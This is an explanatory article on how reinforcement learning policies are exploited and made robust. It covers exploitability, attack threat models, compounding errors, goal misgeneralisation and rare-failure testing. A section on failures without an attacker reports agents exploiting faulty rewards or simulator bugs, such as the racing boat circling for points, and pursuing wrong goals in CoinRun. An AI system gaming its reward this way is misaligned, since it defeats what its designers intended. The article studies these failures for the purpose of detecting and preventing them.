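# How reinforcement learning policies are exploited, and the methods for making them robust and safe

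## Policies, exploitation and the meaning of robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. After each action, the situation changes and the program receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the program shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. This rule is now usually a neural network. Such policies have reached superhuman play in chess and Go, and researchers have applied them to robots and self-driving cars.

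Training of this kind aims for a high average reward, which does not guarantee good performance in situations that someone chooses deliberately or that arise by bad luck. A policy with an excellent average may fail badly when an attacker changes a few pixels of its input, when an opponent steers a game into an unusual position, or when a real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. Research on robust and safe reinforcement learning covers these failures and remedies for them, including training against attackers, limits on harm, components that overrule dangerous actions, and mathematical proof.

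### Tasks, returns and values

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ (the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), a reward for each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, a person has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

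The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value $v_\pi(s)$ of a state is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. The action value $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The difference $q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$ is the advantage of the action, or how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. By the Bellman equation, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. A learner can therefore improve its estimates from single steps, without waiting for the end of an episode.

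All these quantities are expectations. A disaster that happens once in a million episodes hardly moves them.

### Three ways to learn a policy

Value-based methods learn the value of each action and pick the action with the highest value. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) introduced the best-known example, the deep Q-network (DQN), which was trained on seven Atari games from screen images. The network takes in the last four frames and estimates the best return achievable after each available action. The agent stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory, draws random batches from it, and moves each estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. To explore, the agent takes a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Otherwise it takes the action with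 the highest estimate. DQN outperformed earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's own parameters. The agent acts for a while, estimates the advantage $\hat A$ of each action it took (roughly, the return that followed minus the learned value of the state), then makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. An update that is too large can ruin the policy. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, puts a brake on this. Let $r$ now stand for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

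$$\min\big(r\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r, 0.8, 1.2)\,\hat A\big),$$

so that raising a good action's ratio above 1.2, or pushing a bad one's below 0.8, brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same objective with no brake averaged −0.39. The method has spread well beyond robots: *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the clipped objective as its starting point for training language models.

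Training an agent to play against an opponent requires supplying that opponent. In self-play, the agent plays against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero, starting from random moves and given only the rules, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. But plain self-play is known to overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones (*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For that reason, OpenAI's Dota 2 system played a fifth of its training games against its own past versions (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In some games, the learning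 never settles. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, point out that the learning dynamics behind ordinary policy gradients can cycle, even in games small enough to write down as a table of payoffs.

### Exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is such a game, and it gives a simple example of how an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

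| Opponent | Policy wins | Policy loses | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 30% | 20% | +0.1 |
| Always paper | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Always scissors | 50% | 30% | +0.2 |
| One third each, at random | 33% | 33% | 0 |

The policy breaks even against the random opponent, as a perfect player would, so no number of such games will reveal its weakness. But it can expect to be 300 points down after a thousand games against an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent can exploit this policy despite being a poor player in general, who would lose every game to someone who always plays scissors.

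Game theory has a measure for this. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss, the best response to a policy is the opponent that holds it to the lowest expected payoff. The value of the game, $v^*$, is what a player can guarantee by playing as well as possible. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the loss of a policy $\pi$ against its best response $b(\pi)$ as

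$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)),$$

and average this over the players to get exploitability. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0, so the policy above has exploitability 0.3. When both players are already playing best responses to each other, neither can gain by changing alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and exploitability there is zero. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

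Real programs also show a gap between average and worst-case performance. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) collected 43 bots, most of them from programming competitions of the early 2000s, and ran them against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. A bot named Phasenbott won by 232 points on average but lost by 112 to the opponent it did worst against. Shofar won by only 152 on average but never lost by more than 17. Which of the two is better depends on the opponents they face. A bot can still do well on both measures, at least in this field. Greenberg, a competition winner, had the highest average (288), and its worst loss was about 4 points.

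Those worst losses probably understate exploitability, which is a maximum over all possible opponents, because 43 bots are a small sample of them. When Lanctot and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents to beat each bot, they found that the bot's most damaging existing opponent inflicted, on average, only about three quarters of the loss that the trained attacker did. Exploitability can't be calculated exactly in large games, since the calculation has to visit the whole tree of possible play, and Timbers and colleagues put Go at around $10^{170}$ decision points. They instead hold the victim's policy fixed, an approach that underlies much of the later work on attacks. The victim is then part of the attacker's environment, so the game becomes an ordinary one-player task and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for a best response. *NashPG* (2025) also treats small and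 large games differently, calculating exploitability exactly for two small poker games and training a new PPO attacker for larger games.

An attacker found this way proves that a policy has a weakness, but it gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, so a failed attack is little evidence of robustness. In Leduc poker, a simplified game small enough to compute exploitability exactly, the learned attacker of Timbers and colleagues found 4.46 of the 4.78 points available, summed over both seats. The victim had trained for 100,000 episodes and was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing at random (4.74).

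Exploitability can also miss large differences in skill between policies. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Each loses every game against its best response, so both get the same score. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training an attacker needs.

### Where an attacker or an accident gets in

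Acting as an opponent is only one way to attack a policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or the policy itself, and note that attacks can happen during or after training. Most of these targets can also be disturbed without an attacker.

| Entry point | Attack | Accident |
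|---|---|---|
| Observations | Altering a camera image before the policy receives it | Dirt on the lens |
| Actions | Overriding part of a motor command | A worn motor |
| Dynamics | Pushing a robot, moving an obstacle | A floor unlike the simulator's |
| Other agents | An opponent trained to beat this victim | A player with an unusual style |
| Rewards | Tampering with the scores during training | A bug in the scoring code |
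| Training data | Planting false records | Faulty logs |

Tampering with rewards or training data matters only while the policy is learning, but the other four can be used against a finished policy. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) points out that changes to the environment may also arise unintentionally, from the gap between training and use, so an attack can also test how a policy handles accidental changes. The test is harsh, though, because an attacker looks for the worst change rather than a random one.

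A threat model specifies what the attacker can see, what it can change, and by how much. For attacks on observations, the limit is usually a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the most that any pixel or sensor reading may change at each step. Small changes can still do great damage because they compound, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses. One wrong action leads to a state the policy would not otherwise have entered, where it receives another altered observation. The paper also warns that an attack with too much power can make the task impossible, in which case a poor score is not evidence of a weak policy.

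Attackers have roughly three levels of access to a victim. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which small change of input would shift the output most. With black-box access, it has only the victim's behaviour, which is enough for the paper player in rock-paper-scissors, who only needs to count moves. Grey-box access lies between the two, and usage of the term varies. It can mean that the attacker knows the training algorithm but not the weights, or that it can see the victim's action probabilities. The attacker of Timbers and colleagues is grey-box because its search uses the victim's move probabilities. Keeping the weights secret is a weak defence, because attackers can often build an attack on their own network and transfer it to the victim, as researchers demonstrated early on against DQN.

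### Robust, safe and general

"The policy works well" can mean at least four things. High average performance is a high expected return, $J(\pi)$, under the conditions of training. Robustness is the worst expected return over a stated set $\mathcal{N}$ of attackers or conditions:

$$\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} J(\pi, \nu).$$

"Robustness" has a definite meaning only when the set of conditions it covers is specified. In a robust MDP, for example, this is a set of possible transition probabilities. Safety means keeping some measure of harm below a limit, whatever the return. Generalisation is performance on new but ordinary cases that were not chosen to cause failure.

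The can-collecting robot shows how a policy can have the best possible average reward and still be unsafe. Suppose a search brings in two cans and waiting brings in one. A search on high charge runs the battery low half the time, and a search on low charge runs it flat one time in ten, with no cans from that trip. A robot that always searches averages a reward of 1.58 per step over the long run, while one that goes home whenever the charge is low averages 1.33. Always searching is therefore the optimal policy, even though it strands the robot about once every twelve steps. A larger penalty for stranding would change this only if it exceeded 6, at which point the optimal policy would never strand the robot. A designer who could tolerate one stranding every fifty steps does better to state that limit directly, as in a constrained MDP.

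The cautious robot is safe but not robust. It stays safe only as long as a search begun on high charge never empties the battery. Once the battery has aged enough that such a search can empty it, the same policy strands the robot too.

Playing each move in rock-paper-scissors at random a third of the time is perfectly robust against opponents, but its average score is poor. It only breaks even on average against a bot that always plays rock. The Greenberg bot's average winning margin was 288 points a match.

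Go programs generalise but are not robust. They play at a superhuman level in positions not seen in training, which arise in nearly every game, yet opponents trained against a particular program have found ways to beat it. In earlier work, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to exploit their own version of AlphaZero. Which new cases a program should be expected to handle is partly a matter of choice. *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go well, which few people would consider a flaw.

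A policy that is robust against every opponent can also lose that robustness when the payoffs change. Holeček and Lisý use a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which every payoff doubles when at least one player chooses paper. The one-third policy, which no opponent can beat on average under the usual rules, loses an average of a third of a point per game in this variant to an opponent who always plays scissors, because it wins 1 point when it plays rock and loses 2 when it plays paper.

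## Why high average reward leaves weaknesses

The rock-paper-scissors player that broke even against random play and lost steadily to paper is an invented example, but there is a general argument for expecting similar weaknesses in trained policies. It has four premises:

1. Training maximises expected return over the states that the policy visits.
2. Behaviour in states that the policy rarely visits is therefore barely constrained.
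3. An attacker can make those states common.
4. One wrong action changes all later states, so errors compound.

Premise 1 is true by definition of the training objective. Premise 2 is partly a theorem about how strongly each state influences training, and experiments on simulated robots show how poor the resulting behaviour can be. Premise 3 depends on what the attacker can do, though there is a proof that very limited abilities can be enough. Researchers have proved premise 4 for some kinds of learner and measured it in others. Explanations of why neural networks are so sensitive to tiny changes of input are still conjectures.

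### The cost of a rare failure

Suppose a failure reduces an episode's return by 100 points and happens by chance once in 10,000 episodes. It lowers the average return by 100/10,000, or 0.01 points. If an opponent can force the failure, the policy loses 100 points every time.

Testing is unlikely to reveal such a failure. A developer who runs 1,000 test episodes has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The average return won't reveal it either. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, reducing the standard error of the average to 0.01 takes a million episodes.

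Training can even make the failure more common, because a change that does so can still raise the average return. For example, a change to the policy might add 0.02 to the average return through ordinary play and lose 0.01 by doubling the frequency of the failure, for a net gain of 0.01.

### Rarely visited states

How much a state influences training depends on how often the policy visits it. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact relation for the simplest kind of policy, which stores a separate probability for every action in every state. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the share of time that the policy spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. The rate at which expected return rises with the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is then

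$$\frac{\partial V^\pi}{\partial \pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, d^\pi(s)\, q_\pi(s,a).$$

If the policy visits one state a thousandth as often as another with the same action values, the rarer state has a thousandth of the influence, and a state the policy never visits has none. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the speed at which ordinary gradient methods find a good policy unavoidably depends on how well the starting states used in training cover the states an optimal policy would visit.

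A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so training on common states also changes its behaviour in rare ones. This may improve that behaviour, but this has to be tested experimentally.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested this by having one agent take over a simulated robot from another partway through a run. They trained 160 agents on four robots, ten for each combination of robot and training method. The takeover states came only from the first agent's best runs, so a competent policy could carry on from them. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot fell or otherwise failed badly enough for the simulator to stop. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a training method that rewards randomness in the policy as well as return.

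| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, states of other PPO agents | SAC, own states | SAC, states of other SAC agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9 | 81.6 | 0.9 | 38.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.0 | 70.1 | 0.8 | 26.9 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 56.5 | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Ant | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Unfamiliar states are dangerous only in tasks where mistakes are hard to recover from. Each humanoid agent had learned its own way of holding its upper body, and often lost its balance when it had to continue from a different posture. The ant has four legs and is hard to tip over, so gaps in its training did little harm.

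Lan and colleagues then restarted SAC agents during training from states that the same agents had passed through earlier. In most settings this cut takeover failures by a factor of more than three without lowering ordinary performance, which is good evidence that narrow experience was a large part of the problem.

### How an attacker reaches them

An attacker can cause failures that would rarely happen by chance. Suppose a task's states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and a policy acts correctly except in slices a millionth wide, one at every hundredth. The slices cover one ten-thousandth of the line, so a randomly chosen state almost never falls in one. But every state is within 0.01 of a slice, so an attacker who can shift the policy's observation by up to 0.01 can trigger a wrong action in any state.

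*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can err in only a tiny fraction of states while almost every state has a neighbouring observation that produces a wrong action. In the task it constructs, this can happen however close the learned action values are to the true ones on average. If the largest error is also small, the vulnerable region in that task shrinks to roughly the width of the attacker's reach. Ordinary DQN and PPO training reduces an average error, but the theorem shows only that such policies can exist, not that training usually produces them.

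Experiments confirm that deliberate interference does more damage than random interference of the same kind. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removes some of the actions available to agents trained by self-play. Across variants of Leduc poker, the benefit of choosing which actions to remove grew with the size of the game. Targeted removal had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in one with 5,531.

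The attacker must still be able to bring about the rare state. An opponent in Go can only play legal moves, so a position that the policy plays badly is no threat if no sequence of legal moves reaches it. But legal moves were enough to defeat the superhuman program KataGo.

### How errors compound

If later actions bring the system back on course after a mistake, little is lost. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures whether they do. Start the same policy from two states a tiny distance $d_0$ apart, and let $d_t$ be the distance between the two runs after $t$ steps. The exponent is the average rate at which the gap grows per step:

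$$\lambda_1 \approx \frac{\ln d_t - \ln d_0}{t}.$$

The gap between two runs changes roughly as $e^{\lambda_1 t}$, an approximation that becomes exact in the limit of a vanishingly small starting gap and an infinitely long run. The runs converge if $\lambda_1$ is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. The system is chaotic if the runs separate but both stay within a bounded region, so the policy's behaviour remains recognisable while its exact course becomes unpredictable.

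Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this for three training methods on seven simulated control tasks with no randomness. The methods were SAC, TD3 (a related method whose policy always picks the same action in the same state) and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on imagined runs. Young and Pugeault displaced the starting state by $10^{-4}$ along each of its dimensions and measured how the displacements grew over 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps to keep them small. They averaged the results over 20 starting states for each of three training runs.

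With no controller, the exponent was zero on every task. SAC and TD3 made the three simplest tasks stable: moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these. All three methods were chaotic on the harder tasks: making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a "cheetah" run. Dreamer V3 had an exponent of 0.169 on the standing task, which means a gap doubles about every four steps and grows 10,000-fold in about 55.

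Diverging states don't always mean lost reward, since two walkers can be out of step with each other and both be walking well. Young and Pugeault measured separately whether rewards diverged. Rewards converged on the three simple tasks, even for Dreamer V3, but diverged on the walker and cheetah tasks. In one example, changing a walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees put it on a clearly different course after 50 steps and changed its total reward. Young and Pugeault suggest that an attacker could exploit this by repeatedly nudging the system towards its worst runs, but they did not build such an attack.

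Their remedy, for Dreamer V3 only, is a penalty during training. The learned model predicts three possible futures from the same state, and the penalty grows with the differences between them. The table shows the results, and its last column gives performance under random noise in the observations.

| Task | Exponent, without and with penalty | Reward, without and with penalty | Effect of penalty under noise |
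|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.033, −0.028 | 870, 881 | no test |
| Cartpole balance | 0.025, 0.023 | 979, 971 | better |
| Cartpole swing-up | 0.015, 0.024 | 781, 866 | better |
| Walker stand | 0.169, 0.065 | 973, 962 | similar |
| Walker walk | 0.161, 0.141 | 949, 951 | better |
| Walker run | 0.135, 0.111 | 646, 698 | better |
| Cheetah run | 0.034, 0.028 | 738, 675 | similar |

The penalty lowered the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but only one became stable. Lower exponents also may not explain the better results under noise. The standing walker's exponent fell by far the most, but its results didn't improve, while the swing-up task's results improved even though its exponent rose.

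The reward may be part of the cause. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) points out that the reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the policy can let everything else drift. The method records a trained policy's best run, then trains the policy further to stay close to that run in every observed dimension. For SAC on the walking humanoid, this cut the exponent from 0.192 to 0.003 and slightly raised the reward. PPO did less well, and on the walking task for the two-legged walker, its exponent rose slightly and its reward fell from 961 to 904. The experiments measured divergence and reward, not resistance to attack.

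*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can compound exponentially when a policy learns from recordings of an expert. Even in physical systems that damp out disturbances by themselves, a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors in use that exceed its errors on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The recordings can fit two different systems equally well, and the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. The result extends to reinforcement learning from a fixed set of records, but not to policies that keep practising in their environment.

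Chaos also interferes with learning itself. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, bound how far the returns from two nearby starting states can differ. Let $K_f$ be the most that one step can stretch the gap between two states, and $K_R$ the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. Over $T$ steps, the returns differ by at most

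$$K_R \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\gamma K_f)^t$$

per unit of initial gap. With $K_f = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to about 57,000 times $K_R$ after 100 steps. Two almost identical states may then lead to success and to failure, and a learner that estimates only the expected return ends up with a figure in between that describes neither.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole spread of possible returns rather than only their average. Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that this spread changes gradually from state to state, provided the environment contains enough noise for nearby states to have similar distributions of next states. The proof does not cover a chaotic system with no noise and perfect observation. In their experiments, a distributional version of DQN clearly helped on two simulated fluid flows, where the chaos persists whatever the agent does, but brought little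 or no consistent gain on two mathematical systems that the agent could learn to stabilise. PPO, which is not distributional, learned about five times faster than either version of DQN and had the highest return on three of the four tasks. Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in its actions, which smooths out the irregularities. None of these tests involved an attacker, so they measure how well a policy learns under chaos but not how robust it is afterwards.

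### Fragile input features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential explanation for why small changes to an image can mislead a neural network. They argued that image classifiers rely on patterns that help predict the right label but that tiny alterations can destroy. People don't notice these patterns. Training for average accuracy doesn't discourage networks from using them, because they are useful on unaltered images.

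Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for the same thing in policies trained on six Atari games with a refinement of DQN. Korkmaz took the input from one moment of play, calculated the direction in which the smallest change would alter the policy's action, and added a fixed pattern in that direction to every input in a different episode. Korkmaz measured damage on a scale from 0, the normal score, to 1, the score from always choosing the worst action. Random noise of the same size caused damage of 0.03 to 0.08, compared with 0.52 to 1.00 for the calculated pattern and 0.31 to 0.99 for a pattern calculated from a different game.

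Patterns from ordinary policies also worked on adversarially trained policies. On the three games tested, the damage was 0.40 to 1.00 when the patterns came from the same game and 0.24 to 0.66 when they came from another. In some games, the altered inputs pushed the policy towards one action. In *CrazyClimber*, 71% of the changed actions became the same one, as one would expect if the pattern imitates a feature that the policy associates with that action.

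However, whether a pattern from one game also works in another depends on the method used to calculate it. With a second standard method, patterns from another game did no more damage than noise in three of the six games. Korkmaz concludes that the fragile features belong to the games. But all the policies came from the DQN family, so the similarity might also come from the networks.

Patterned changes to a policy's inputs can have a larger effect than random noise partly because their individual effects add up. Suppose an action's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs with weights of equal size, and each input changes by the same small amount. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the total effect is 10,000 times that of one change. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the total is typically about 100 times that of one change. Real networks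 are not weighted sums, but *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the shared directions as a sign that policies learn something approximately linear.

Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that this may be the main cause of adversarial examples, though they note that researchers have not agreed on a mechanism. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, combines the two explanations in a toy network that represents 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, including in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. But Elimadi designed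 the weak features to be fragile, and the network only had to reproduce its input. Neither study tested a reinforcement learning policy.

### Objections

Greater capability or more training does not reliably remove these weaknesses. Li and colleagues study a setting where an altered observation never changes which action is best. In that setting, an exactly optimal policy is also as robust as possible. But greater capability usually means a better average, and their theorem shows that the average error can shrink towards zero while almost every state remains open to attack. In *When Actions Disappear*, extended training did not restore the victims' performance. KataGo was already far stronger than any human player when it lost to trained opponents.

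Agents with very different designs have these weaknesses, although design affects how severe they are, as the differences between SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on the simple control tasks suggest. The victims in *When Actions Disappear* included agents trained by tabular Q-learning, which stores its values in a table and uses no neural network. In Go, a trained attacker also beat a program built on a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network. The fragile-features explanation may well be specific to neural networks, but the argument from rarely visited states applies to anything trained for average return.

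Making networks smoother, the fix proposed in the third objection, solves only part of the problem. Penalties that encourage smoothness help against altered observations, because they limit how much a small change in the observation can change the action. They can't help against an opponent who alters nothing. For example, a policy that always plays rock is perfectly smooth but loses every game to paper. The penalties also don't give the policy experience of unfamiliar states. In the takeover tests of Lan and colleagues, humanoid agents trained with PPO and a smoothness penalty failed from 63% of the states in which they took over from ordinary PPO agents, which is better than the 82% for plain PPO but still very poor.

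Smoothness can contribute to compounding error. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues applies to smooth imitators, and in their experiments more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, accumulated less error. They also prove that plain imitation limits compounding error if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states and the expert reliably steadies the system.

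## Failures in rare situations without an attacker

An edge-case failure happens when chance or a new setting, rather than an attacker, brings a policy to a state it handles badly. For example, a robot may happen to start in an awkward posture that comes up once in 100,000 runs. A new setting can make such states common. If a warehouse moves its shelves, its robots may face a layout every day that they never saw in training.

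### Missing skills, wrong goals and exploited flaws

The simplest cause of such failures is that the policy never learned a skill it needs. In the takeover tests of Lan and colleagues, the humanoid agents fell because they had never learned to balance when starting from another agent's posture.

A policy can also keep its skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it may be more dangerous than a lack of skill, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can reach bad states that an incompetent one would not.

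The fault may also lie in the reward or the simulator, which the policy then exploits. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how a badly specified reward can lead an agent to collect reward at the expense of what its designers wanted. The best-known case is a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Policies can exploit simulator errors in a similar way. For example, the physics code might push a robot's foot upwards slightly too hard whenever it sinks into the floor. A policy rewarded for speed may then learn to shuffle along using this extra energy, which a real floor does not supply.

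| Cause | Behaviour | Return under the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Falls, crashes or gets stuck | Low |
| Wrong goal | Competent, but aimed at something else | Low |
| Flaw in reward or simulator | Competent at something nobody wanted | High |

A test that records only the return will count a policy that exploits a flaw as successful. To detect the exploit, someone has to watch the policy's behaviour, score it in another way, or try the policy outside the simulator.

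### The wrong goal in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on it with PPO for 200 million steps, using 100,000 automatically generated levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable place. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

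The success rate can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with an agent that got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the paper's baseline agent. An agent moving right will run into many coins by accident. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it.

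Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was heading for. The network that estimates the value of states during training gave its highest values to states at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and continued to the right. The value estimates were tied to the wall and the policy to moving right, so neither was tied to the coin.

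Training on 100,000 levels had not prevented this, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. A maze game needed more variety, as agents trained with cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

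When several goals fit the training rewards, the policy may learn whichever one is easier to learn or gives more frequent feedback. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which requires keys. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

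Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a missing skill. They compare how probable a path is if the policy is heading for some goal with how probable it is if the policy only reacts to what is in front of it. On paths they constructed in a 20-by-20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a mostly random path. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

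### Why random testing misses rare failures

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent episode, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ episodes is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a policy fails in a small fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent test episodes is about $e^{-pn}$. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about $3/p$ episodes. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 episodes on average, that is about 30,000 episodes.

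In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a self-driving car company for which the harm from one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. To show with 95% confidence that its car causes less than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without an accident.

This arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble actual use. In CoinRun, testing the agent on more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would never have revealed that it had learned the wrong goal.

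### Learning where to look

Uesato and colleagues looked for failures in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a humanoid had to stay standing from a random starting posture. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Such an agent fails too rarely for a program to learn what its failures have in common.

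Earlier versions of the agent fail much more often, so Uesato and colleagues used records from the agent's training to train a network that predicts the probability of failure. The network bases its prediction on the starting situation, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To find failures, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 postures at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Every candidate came from the ordinary distribution of situations, so the failures they found could also have happened by chance.

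The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure, as the median over five agents.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying failures from training | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | no help | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

The median reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The reduction in computing time, including the time to train the predictor, was 27-fold and 61-fold. Replaying old failures found no failures for one humanoid agent, because an agent can learn to handle the exact starting points where it once failed and still fail from others.

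Finding one failure does not reveal how common failures are. To estimate that, Uesato and colleagues tested risky situations more often than they naturally arise and corrected for this in the average. A failure in a situation that they tested ten times too often counts as a tenth of a failure. If $d(x)$ is the natural frequency of situation $x$, $q(x)$ its frequency in the tests, and $c_t$ is 1 when test $t$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

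$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{d(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t.$$

This estimate is right on average for any $q$ that includes every situation where the agent can fail. It varies least when $q(x)$ is proportional to $d(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the true probability of failure from $x$. With the predictor used in place of $f$, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 for driving.

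Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different stages of training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so the latest version was not reliably the safest.

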